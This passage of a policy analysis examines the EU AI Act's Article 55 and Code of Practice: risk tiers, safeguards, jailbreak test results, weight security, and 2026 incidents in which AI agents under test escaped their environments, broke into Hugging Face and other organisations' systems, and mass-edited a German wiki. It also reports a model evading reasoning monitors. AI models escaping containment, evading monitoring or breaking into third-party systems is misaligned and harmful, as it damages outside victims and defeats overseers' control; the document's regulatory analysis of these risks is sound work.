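These difficulties are smaller for some risks. Caputo and colleagues think cyberattacks are a good place to start, because cybersecurity has established methods and incident reports, and minor AI-enabled attacks are likely to appear before catastrophic ones. A limit on the added damage from ransomware would be rough, but far less speculative than one on loss of control.

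### What the Oxford meeting recommended

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss what makes a good risk tier. Caputo and colleagues recommend numerical tiers wherever possible, such as an X% chance of Y harm. Where numbers would be too uncertain, they recommend that companies use concrete scenarios, with the full scenario as the highest tier and partial versions as lower ones. Tiers based on capabilities are their last choice.

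The Code nearly reverses this order, making capabilities compulsory and risk estimates optional. The reason is practical, since a company can test whether a model writes exploits but can only estimate how many criminals will use them. However, a capability tier doesn't show how much harm anyone expects, so two companies could set the same tier and accept very different levels of danger.

Caputo and colleagues illustrate the numerical approach with a grid. A fairly insignificant harm might be acceptable at an 85% chance but not at 95%, and a serious harm might be acceptable at 1% but not at 5%. They also want larger safety margins where measurements are less reliable and in the higher tiers. If the Code had included that rule, a company would have to use a larger margin for a model that can attack a power grid than for one that writes simple malware.

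They are more cautious about benefits. A model that finds flaws in software can help defenders repair them, so holding it back may leave some flaws unrepaired. They think that benefits should eventually count, but that nobody can yet compare benefits such as faster medical research with lives lost in an attack. Until then, they would have tiers focus on harm. Commitment 4 neither lists benefits among the things a company must consider nor excludes them, so a company could use vague benefits to excuse a risk that it has measured fairly well.

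They disagree most clearly with present practice about who should set the limit. Companies understand the technology best and should do much of the assessment, they argue, but governments and the public should decide how much risk society accepts. Surveys, or studies of the risks people already accept in other areas, could help to find that level. Participants agreed that the current division of work between companies, governments and outside assessors was probably not the best one, but they did not agree on what should replace it. Murray, whose group built the ransomware model, is a co-author, so the preference for numbers is unsurprising, but the argument about who should decide does not depend on that preference.

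### Is a company's own limit worth anything?

Defenders of the Code can reply that a limit a company sets for itself still constrains it. A signatory must confirm its Framework at least two weeks before placing a model on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. It must record how and why it made each later change, so a company that raised its limit the week before a launch would have to document it. At least once a year, it must check whether it has followed its own rules and list any cases in which it has not.

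Setting a rule in advance also changes the argument inside the company. Once engineers have written that a certain test result calls for stronger safeguards, a manager who wants to launch anyway has to explain why the rule was wrong. Without the rule, the manager could say that the result didn't look too bad. OpenAI's handling of Astra is some evidence for this. The company delayed parts of development and release after the model approached a threshold that OpenAI had set more than a year earlier, when no AI Act fine was possible.

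The defenders also argue that no regulator yet knows the right figure. If the Commission had set one in 2025, it would have relied on tests that are now too easy for the best models. The Commission can at least compare the methods that different companies use.

This is a good argument against choosing a precise number for every risk now, but a weaker one for leaving the choice to companies, because not knowing the right limit is no special reason to trust the party that profits from a high one. A regulator could start with less, by requiring every signatory to state its acceptable level of harm for one cyber scenario in the same units, or to use a minimum safety margin where tests no longer measure the model's full ability. Companies would still do the calculations, but outsiders could see who was accepting more risk.

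Such rules would not need a new law. In their statement on the final text, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting asked the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and the AI Office to provide continuing guidance in between.

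## What counts as mitigation, and how can anyone tell that it works?

Mitigating a risk means reducing it, and neither the Act nor the Code requires a provider to eliminate it. A company that had to rule out all misuse could hardly release a useful model, because much of the knowledge that helps someone develop a vaccine is also useful for handling a virus. Under Commitment 5 of the Code, a signatory's safeguards must make systemic risks acceptable by the signatory's own criteria. CSET describes the process as a loop that ends only when every identified risk is at an acceptable level.

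The risks also have to stay at an acceptable level, so Samwald and colleagues expect signatories to keep checking their safeguards for as long as the model is in use. The effort should be proportionate to the risk. According to the Code's recitals, precise safeguards are preferable to blunt ones but take more work. A precise filter might, for example, block help with weapons without hampering medical research.

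The Code divides mitigations into three kinds. Safety measures change what the model does or who can use it, security measures stop people from stealing it, and governance measures concern how the company makes decisions.

### How a safeguard changes a scenario

In the ransomware example, the expected damage depended on the number of attackers, their attempts, their chance of success and the damage per success. Each safeguard lowers one or more of these.

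| Safeguard | What it mainly reduces | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | What the model knows, and so the attacker's chance of success | The attacker supplies the missing knowledge |
| Training the model to refuse | The chance that a request gets a useful answer | The attacker disguises the request or retrains the model |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | The same chance, and further attempts if the company bans the user | The filter covers only some subjects |
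| Access for vetted users only | The number of attackers who can use the model | A customer lies, or loses control of an account |
| Protecting the model's parameters | The number of attackers with an unguarded copy | An insider or a foreign intelligence service steals them |
| Tools for defenders | The damage from a successful attack | Defenders adopt them too late |
| Clear responsibility inside the company | The chance that a known failure goes unrepaired | Managers overrule the people who warn them |

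Companies usually combine several safeguards. Suppose, with invented figures, that people would make 1,000 malicious requests a year. Identity checks keep out half, refusal training stops 90% of the rest, and an output filter catches 95% of what remains:

1,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 2.5

That calculation assumes the layers fail independently. If every disguise that gets past the refusal training also gets past the filter, the filter adds nothing and 50 requests succeed. A company that tests each layer separately and multiplies the results could therefore understate the risk twentyfold, so it needs to attack all the layers together.

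### What "robust" has to mean

Measure 5.1 lists eight types of safety measure as examples, none of them compulsory. Besides the ones in the table, they include mathematical guarantees about a model's behaviour and ways for AI agents to identify themselves to one another. Whatever a signatory chooses must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The Code mentions two forms of such pressure, jailbreaking (wording requests so that the model complies when it would normally refuse) and fine-tuning attacks (training the model further to remove its safeguards).

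Under Appendix 3.3, the more a company relies on a safeguard, the more testing the safeguard needs. If a model could not help to build a weapon even without safeguards, a failed filter changes little and light testing is enough. If the filter is the main thing stopping a novice from getting usable instructions, the testing must be broad and deep. Anthropic's Mythos 5 is closer to the second case because it is dangerous without its safeguards.

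The testers have to consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got round or disabled them, and how likely they are to become less effective. A 99% refusal rate on a list of plainly worded dangerous questions is evidence only about whether the safeguards work as planned. The company must also describe the limitations of its safeguards in the Model Report. One such limitation is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to spot.

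The Code does not quantify "sufficiently", and the sensible reading depends on the attacker in the scenario. A safeguard that takes an expert a week to break may be enough against a casual attacker but useless against a criminal group with a million dollars. The signatories could agree on common attack tests in the Signatory Taskforce, a joint forum that the AI Office chairs. The European Commission says the taskforce is meant to make application of the Code coherent.

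### What testers have found

The best public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the institute's testers posed as attackers and tried to get forbidden answers out of leading systems. They found a "universal jailbreak", an attack that works across a range of malicious requests, for every system they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

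The best systems became much harder to break. The testers compared two models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second took an expert more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

This comparison covers two models on one of the best-defended subjects, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the field. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems. Attacks outside biology were often much easier, and some malicious requests worked without any jailbreak.

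More capable models were not reliably safer either. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The strength of the safeguards depended mostly on how much work the company had put into them. This is useful to a regulator because it means a weak safeguard usually results from the company's resources and priorities, which it can change.

The tests measure only whether a model complies with a dangerous request, and a compliant answer may still be wrong or too difficult for a novice to follow. The laboratory trial with 153 novices showed that the difference between compliance and useful help can be large.

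The number of hours an expert needs to break a safeguard is also an unreliable measure of its strength. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so an attack that once took a specialist all day may soon take very little human time. Monitoring a model's written reasoning is not a reliable fallback, since GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade it when instructed to.

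On this evidence, a company can credibly claim that its safeguards make misuse slower and more expensive, but not that nobody will break them. The UK AI Security Institute calls the time gained an "adaptation buffer", when software makers can repair flaws and governments can prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap.

The buffer may be short for cyberattacks. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that recent models anyone can download performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A company that relies on delay should therefore explain in its Model Report what it expects defenders to do in that time, and whether half a year is enough.

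### Keeping the model from thieves

Under Commitment 6, each signatory sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to keep away from the model's parameters. Samwald and colleagues require every goal to include two types of attacker.

The first type is an outside group with no government behind it. The glossary describes a team roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The team already has major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. The second type is the insider, such as a disgruntled employee, an industrial spy or an AI model that tries to copy itself out.

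The list of attackers that every company must plan for does not include hostile states. The company must also plan for "other expected threat actors", taking account of what its models can do. A company whose model can break into well-defended systems would have good reason to expect interest from foreign intelligence services. But the Code leaves that judgement to the company, and Appendix 4 mostly describes protections suited to smaller attackers.

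A signatory keeps a register of every device that holds the model's parameters, encrypts the parameters in storage and in transit, and restricts entry to data centres. It limits which people and programs can reach the parameters and reviews the list at least every six months. It also checks the backgrounds of staff with access and runs models inside isolated environments. It may replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same objective.

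Limiting how fast data can leave a system helps protect a model from theft. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, each stored in 2 bytes, would take up 2 terabytes. If an interface lets out no more than 10 gigabytes a day, a thief using it would need 200 days to copy the file. That gives the security team over six months to notice, though it doesn't make theft impossible.

Isolating a model is difficult, even for specialists who test dangerous models. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action directed at real people and organisations. The incident was not a theft of model parameters.

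A signatory checks its security by arranging simulated attacks and paying outsiders to report flaws. It needs regular independent reviews only if its own expertise is inadequate, which the signatory is the first to judge.

Commitment 6 doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. The logic is that a thief would gain nothing by stealing it. If downloadable models stay only months behind closed ones, many closed models will lose this protection while people still use them widely. The exemption also compares capabilities in general, so it could cover a model that is worse than a downloadable rival at most things but better at designing toxins. A careful company would still protect such a model from theft.

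### Responsibility inside the company

The governance measures don't change the model at all. They are supposed to make it less likely that a company overlooks a danger or ignores it. Under Commitment 8, the company assigns four jobs, and the Code presumes that it has done so properly if it follows a model arrangement:

- A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company manages systemic risk.
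- The executives who run research or products own the risks that their work creates.
- Another executive, with no responsibility for research or products, supports and monitors them.
- An internal auditor or similar officer reports to the board on whether the system works.

The separation in the third point matters most. A head of product who also monitors risk has a reason to conclude that the launch can go ahead. The people in these roles must also get enough staff, money, information and computing power. The company promotes a "healthy risk culture". Signs of this include that staff feel able to raise concerns and that the company does not retaliate against those who report risks to the authorities.

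An organisation can have formal safety structures and still seriously neglect safety. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The industry had formal compliance procedures but practised "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, and critical safety problems persisted. A regulator can easily check an organisation chart, but can't test a committee by attacking it, as testers do with a filter. A release that was delayed because the monitoring executive raised a warning would be better evidence than the chart.

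Commitment 10 requires the company to keep detailed descriptions of its models, tests and safety measures for at least ten years after release and to give them to the AI Office on request. The company has to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and not at all for a model it considers as safe as an accepted reference model. CSET regrets this because it limits public scrutiny. The Code already lets companies remove details that would help attackers, such as a filter's weak points, from the summaries, so the need to keep those details secret is a poor reason to publish nothing.

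### What experts thought in 2024

In August 2024, before the Code had a first draft, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked experts which measures would work (*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, 2024). Of the 303 people invited, 76 gave complete answers. They rated 27 measures against four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, CBRN and other threats to public health and safety, and harmful discrimination. They also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

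Eight measures did well on both criteria. Each range in the table shows the lowest and highest levels of agreement, across the different risks, that a measure would be effective.

| Measure | Agreed it would be effective | Place in the final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70–91% | Compulsory reports to the AI Office |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% | Compulsory |
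| Outside audits of the model before release | 62–87% | Compulsory outside tests, with exceptions |
| Outside checks on the company's testing procedure | 63–83% | No separate duty |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% | Non-retaliation as a sign of a healthy culture |
| Risk-focused governance, such as board committees | 59–79% | Compulsory, in a flexible form |
| Limits on intolerable risk, set by a third party | 51–78% | Each company sets its own |
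| Input and output filters | 51–84% | One example among several |

Outside scrutiny ranked particularly high, with almost two-thirds of respondents putting independent audits in their top ten. Several respondents wanted less reliance on specific technical fixes. The survey differs most from the Code on risk limits, because it covered limits that a regulator or standards body would set.

The results are opinions from 2024, and they are fairly optimistic because Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised it. A filter that meets all those conditions differs from the filters that government testers broke. At least 91% of respondents considered each measure technically feasible, but only 24 people commented on feasibility.

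The sample is also small and uneven. Only six respondents (7.9%) worked in industry, although industry made up 17.2% of those invited. People from universities and non-profit groups may worry more about AI and know less about running a safeguard in a product with millions of users. The difference between 62% and 70% is about six respondents, so the exact ranking means little. The survey did not account for costs, and respondents could agree that a measure would work without wanting it to be law.

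### When anyone can download the model

A company that runs its model on its own computers can repair a filter overnight. Once it publishes the parameters, it can no longer do that or carry out the recall that Measure 4.2 mentions. Users can then switch off the filters and cheaply train the model to stop refusing requests.

The Code doesn't ban publishing a model's parameters. The security duty ends once they are public, but the duty to have robust safety measures continues. Because those measures must suit the way the company releases the model, testers should assume that attackers will retrain it. The company must then judge, before publishing the parameters, whether the risk is acceptable with only the safeguards that survive retraining.

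Removing dangerous material from the training data is the most promising candidate, because a model can't reveal what it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. Earlier methods, applied after training, had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile retraining. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, and their unrelated abilities did not suffer.

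That is a large improvement, though the simulated attack still took little compute. By the usual formula, training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or about seven hours on a single H100 under the Commission's assumptions about that chip. Finding the right text is probably the harder part. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool, and anyone who downloads a model can connect it to such a tool.

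Other results are more modest. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic removed CBRN material from a model's pretraining data. This reduced the model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by 33%, which would be like a fall from 40% to 35% on a test where guessing gives 25%. The model kept its beneficial abilities.

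For models trained on biological data, such as protein sequences, the evidence on filtering is mixed. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that retraining could quickly restore the excluded knowledge in some cases. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found filtering effective and selective in protein models that anyone can download, but not necessarily durable against retraining. Filtering therefore looks worthwhile as one layer of mitigation, but on present evidence it would be a weak reason, on its own, to call a published model's risk acceptable.

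Publishing a model has benefits, including independent research and less dependence on a few large companies. A provider can also argue that its model adds little to what rivals already offer, but that argument is much weaker for the first company to publish a model at a new level of capability, and that company could not undo a mistake.

### Harm in other people's products

Some of the risks a provider must mitigate arise in products that it neither designed nor runs. For example, a consultancy might build a tool on a leading model to write political messages tailored to each voter. If every message is lawful and looks harmless, a filter that checks them one at a time finds nothing. The harm comes from millions of messages that exploit people's fears, and only someone who can see the whole campaign would notice it.

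The provider can forbid such campaigns in its terms, check the identity of large customers, look for unusual volumes across accounts and cut off those who break the rules. It can also give other firms tools to detect manipulation. But it can't see what the consultancy does with the text afterwards, and a customer it bans can move to a rival or download a model.

In the Code's recitals, signatories recognise the importance of working with the firms that license, modify or build on their models, but the duties are weaker than this suggests. A signatory must document only what it knows about how others build its model into their systems, which gives it some reason not to ask. However, it must also explain in the Model Report what it has assumed about the model's use and how uncertain it is, so the AI Office would see if the signatory knew nothing.

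Kierans and colleagues go further, arguing that AI companies should keep clear responsibility for downstream harm, even when others misuse their systems. They point to nuclear plants, whose operators remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators failed to take adequate security measures.

The paper's conclusion is broader than the nuclear precedent. The nuclear rule, as the paper describes it, depends on a failure by the operator, but an AI provider may have taken every reasonable precaution. The paper is also mainly about liability, which decides who pays after an accident, whereas Article 55 sets out what a company must do beforehand. The EU abandoned its proposed directive on AI liability in early 2025.

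A narrower version fits Article 55 well. A provider fails to mitigate a misuse if the misuse was foreseeable and the provider could have made it much harder at a reasonable cost but did nothing, whoever owns the final product. In the example, a provider that never looked into why one new customer was generating millions of political messages a week would have failed, but one that promptly banned the customer would not have, even if the campaign continued on someone else's model.

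## Does the duty apply before a model is released?

A company can lose control of a model before any customer has used it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models and data. Soares reported at the time that the agents ran on two OpenAI models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it had never released.

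Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems (Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* describes both companies' incidents). A configuration error had given the models internet access they should not have had. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal one, and that the tests dated back to April. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed a similar case in September, in which a Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a security test.

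Article 55 clearly covers models on the EU market. Lawyers disagree about whether it also covers a model that a company is still testing.

### A duty about development that falls on sellers

Article 55(1)(b) covers risks that come from developing a model as well as from selling and using it. This suggests that the duty begins during development, because a company can't manage the risks of development once development has finished.

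But the duty falls on a "provider", and under Article 3(3) a company is the provider of a general-purpose model only if it places that model on the market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) also excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Recital 97 repeats the exclusion for models that serve only those purposes, and adds that the obligations should apply once a model is on the market. Article 2(8) goes further and exempts research, testing and development before release from the whole Act, except for testing in real-world conditions.

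There are two ways to reconcile these provisions. On what can be called the release reading, the duty begins when the company releases the model, but by then the company must have dealt with the risks that arose during development. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, described the Act in roughly this way in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

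In the Guidelines, the European Commission takes the lifecycle reading, under which the duty applies throughout development. It considers that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, which gives the model its general abilities, and not with any smaller experiments before it. From then on, the provider must assess and mitigate systemic risk continuously, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. The passage on the lifecycle does not mention the research exclusion.

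Suppose a company starts the main training run in January. In June, AI agents running on the model escape from a test and damage another firm's systems, and in November the company releases the model. On the lifecycle reading, the company must report the damage in June. On the release reading, it has no duty until November, by which time it must have dealt with whatever went wrong. If it decides in August that the model is too dangerous to release, the duty never applies to that model on the release reading, so the public gets the least protection from the models that companies consider most dangerous.

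### The argument in October 2026

According to Hardwareluxx's summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), legal experts thought that the Act did not apply to the summer's incidents because it exempts testing before release. A Commission official disagreed, arguing that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports lawyers' argument that the research exemption puts testing outside the Act.

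Four members of the European Parliament also read the Act narrowly, and criticized it for that. The New Indian Express reported their warning that the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase" and leave Europeans unprotected. One of them, Brando Benifei, led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act. His reading doesn't bind a court, but it is awkward for the Commission because he helped to write the text.

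The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, rejected the claim. He said the Commission can enforce the law against any provider from the testing phase onwards if the provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the internal market. A month earlier, the Commission had told Soares that the obligations run from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement, with no condition about the market. Neither Article 2(8) nor the Guidelines' account of the lifecycle contains the condition Regnier added in October, though it makes the Commission's position easier to defend politically because it exempts harmless laboratory work. His reference to "any provider" is also a problem, because under Article 3(3) a company is a provider only in relation to particular models. OpenAI is the provider of the models it sells in Europe, but that doesn't automatically make it the provider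 of a model it has kept to itself.

An agent's unplanned break-in to a real company's network fits poorly within the exception for testing in real-world conditions. Article 3(57) defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, run to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. The Commission could still try to rely on the exception, since the break-in happened outside a laboratory.

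A better argument is that EU courts usually interpret exceptions narrowly. The exclusion exists to protect research, and attacking a stranger's servers is not research, even if the attack began as a test. The company would reply that it was running a test, and that an accident does not change that.

Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office can use its powers while a company is still testing a model. He traced the problem to the Act's design as product legislation. The Act's remedies also reflect that design. The AI Office can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but these measures do little about a model that was never on the market. Pandit suggested that regulators should clarify which other measures they could require, and mentioned restricting internet access until the company has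 fixed its safety problems, which would have been more useful in July than a recall.

### Four cases

If a released model escapes during an internal test, Article 55 applies on both readings because the exclusion covers only work done before release.

In its Guidelines, the European Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, whether the work happens before or after release. Suppose a company retrains its public model to be better at hacking and uses the new version only in its own laboratory. The Commission would consider the company to be testing a model that is already on the market. This could decide the Hugging Face case. If OpenAI's internal research model came from the same pre-training run as a model on sale in Europe, the Commission could treat the two as one, and the argument about unreleased models would no longer apply. OpenAI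 could object that the Guidelines do not bind it and that most people would call them separate models.

The two readings conflict most clearly over an unreleased successor trained from scratch. The best argument for the lifecycle reading is that a company may have to notify the Commission about a model before the main training run begins. Article 52 calls this unfinished model a "general-purpose AI model", so the exclusion in Article 3(63) presumably does not cover every model in training. A defender of the release reading can answer that notification is only an advance warning, which gives the company and the AI Office time to prepare. That answer is possible but hard to reconcile with the Guidelines, under which the duties start as soon as a model meets the condition for notification.

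If the company releases the successor, the choice of reading mostly affects timing, because under either one the company must have assessed the risks by the release date. The choice matters much more if the company cancels the model.

The third case is a company that lets only its own engineers use its best model. The Act covers a firm that supplies an AI system for its own use in the Union, but it has no matching rule for models. This suggests that the legislators did not mean internal use alone to trigger the duties.

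Under Recital 97, the obligations should not apply to a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The company would struggle to call a process inessential if its engineers used the model to write the software behind a public chatbot or to produce the chatbot's training data. The recital adds that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". Taken alone, that sentence would cover a model with systemic risk that is used only internally. But a recital cannot create a duty, and which obligations are "relevant" is open to argument.

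There is a strong practical reason to want the duty to cover models used only inside a company. Engineers may give such a model broad access to the company's computers, so a loss of control could easily happen during internal use first, with no customers to notice it. But the Act's legal basis supports a narrower reading. The EU legislated to regulate its internal market, and a model used only in a California office has little to do with that market until something goes wrong. On the present text, a purely internal model probably falls outside Article 55.

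The last case is a model tested outside the EU that harms a European body. This happened to DseWiki, a German site for developers, though the harm was slight. Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used the site to leave results and links for one another. Independent researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026).

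Where the test took place makes no legal difference, since the Act also covers providers based abroad. But harm in Europe is not enough by itself to bring a model under the Act, because Article 2's rule on foreign companies whose output is used in the Union applies to AI systems, not models. Article 55 covers the agents if they ran on a model that OpenAI sells in Europe. If the model never left the laboratory, Article 55 gives the German site no more protection than an American one, unless a court accepts the Commission's argument about effects on the market, and a dormant wiki would be a poor test case for that argument.

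The victim could still turn to other laws, including those on cybersecurity and data protection, but liability is less certain. Gori pointed out to Soares that, under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. He asked whether an AI company need only say that it didn't want this to happen, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent it.

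### Serious incidents and their deadlines

Where Article 55 applies, the provider must report serious incidents without undue delay. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
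- serious harm to property or the environment.

All four are harms that have already happened. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* describes this as surprising in a law that otherwise concerns risk. The definition also refers to systems, while Article 55 concerns models. This difference matters little for an agent, which is a model with tools and software around it and so counts as a system in the ordinary sense.

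Under Commitment 9 of the Code, a signatory must submit its first report within two days for harm to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other types of harm. The deadline is longer for a death than for a breach, possibly because a breach can spread within hours, while it may take longer to establish whether a chatbot contributed to a death. If the incident continues, the signatory must send an update at least every four weeks, and it must send a final report within 60 days of the incident's end. It can cover several similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest, and it must keep its records for at least five years (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

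These deadlines come from the Code, though some commentators, such as the law firm BCLP in a note, attribute them to the Act. A company that has not signed the Code is therefore bound only by the Act's vaguer standard of "without undue delay".

The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, the parallel duty for high-risk systems, gives some indication of how closely a model has to be involved in an incident. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that an indirect link is enough, such as a wrong analysis by an AI system that leads a doctor to make a harmful decision. But according to A&O Shearman, a company has to report breaches of fundamental rights only if they interfere with those rights significantly and on a large scale.

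### Did the summer's incidents qualify?

| Incident | Effect on outsiders | Did the company tell the Commission? | Serious incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Agents entered its working systems | Yes | Very probably, as a cybersecurity breach |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | Models entered their working systems | Yes | Probably |
| Three companies (Google) | A model guessed credentials and entered their systems | Not publicly known | Possibly |
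| DseWiki (OpenAI) | Thousands of unwanted edits and some attempts to exploit flaws | Reports conflict | Probably not |
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | An alleged attempt to exploit a flaw | No formal report | Not if the attempt failed |

Even the Hugging Face incident does not clearly meet the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49). Nobody died, and the company found no effect on its customers' other models or data. The clearest reason it qualifies is that the Guidelines and the Code add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list of serious incidents. For a signatory of the Code such as OpenAI, that largely settles whether the incident counts. A company that has not signed could argue that the Commission added a category the legislators left out.

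OpenAI seems to have met the deadline. Its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the discovery to 20 July, so a first report was due by 25 July. Gokmen (2026) reported in *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing, carried out cyberattack* that the company publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July. According to The Indian Express, Commission officials said that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them before going public. An informal briefing may not contain everything the Code requires, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* confirms that OpenAI reported this incident to the AI Office.

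In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The same attack by a model with no connection to anything on the market would raise the whole dispute about testing, and an attack that failed at the last step would cause no harm to report.

The evidence of serious harm is slightly weaker in Anthropic's case. Entering a system through a weak password is less dramatic than what happened at Hugging Face, but Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems, which is hard to dismiss as minor. The timing is also stranger, since the tests dated back to April but Anthropic disclosed the incidents only at the end of July. This delay did not necessarily breach the Code, because each deadline starts when the company learns that its model was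 involved.

The Next Web wrote that OpenAI had filed a report on DseWiki, but Euractiv later wrote that it had not. Regnier confirmed "an incident report" from OpenAI but, in the words quoted, didn't say which incident it covered, so he may have been referring to the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI treated the wiki as a case of misalignment (the model behaving in ways its makers did not intend) rather than a security incident. It said the field had no clear standard for reporting such cases. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI had signed a code with reporting deadlines, but accepts that the wiki does not fit neatly into any of the code's categories.

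That seems right for each individual agent, since the average agent made fewer than five edits. It is less clear whether thousands of small intrusions can add up to one serious incident. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft guidance on high-risk systems for assuming that one system causes one event. That assumption leaves out events caused by many agents together, of which the wiki is a mild example.

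### Near misses

RubyGems is a public registry from which programmers download ready-made software. Independent researchers reported in September that OpenAI agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. If the researchers are right and the attack failed, this was a near miss, because a successful attack on such a registry could have reached a great many programs and caused serious harm.

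The Act does not require companies to report near misses. Under the Code, however, signatories must consider them when they look for systemic risks, and a near miss can be a reason to update a Model Report. If a serious incident follows, the company must also describe any related pattern of near misses it has found. No deadline applies to a near miss that is not followed by a serious incident.

There is a reasonable case for this, because a company that tests hacking agents produces many failed attacks every day, and the AI Office would learn little from a daily list of them. But a reporting rule could be much narrower. It could require a report whenever a model under test reaches a real outside system without permission, whether or not it does damage. The RubyGems and DseWiki cases would both qualify, while a failed attack on a simulated network would not.

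In September, OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misalignment. That may help, but in late November *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding how, when and what to report. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California has since introduced its own duty, but its officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which cites that decision, also criticises the EU's rules for not requiring an independent investigation after an incident. The AI Office may therefore have to rely on the company's own explanation of why its model escaped.

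It may also never hear of the escape. In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the technology Commissioner, said that companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. The AI Office had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe.

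The Code expects signatories to look for serious incidents, for instance by following media reports and making it easy for outsiders to report problems. Neither method would have revealed a break-in that the victim had not noticed. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing its own test records, apparently because of what happened at OpenAI. A company that doesn't check its records may never learn enough to start the five-day deadline.

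## How does the Commission check compliance, and what has it done so far?

The European Commission can question a provider, test its model, order changes or a withdrawal, and impose a fine. By early December 2026 it had sent several rounds of questions, but it had not announced any test, order or fine involving a provider of a general-purpose AI model.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
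|---|---|---|
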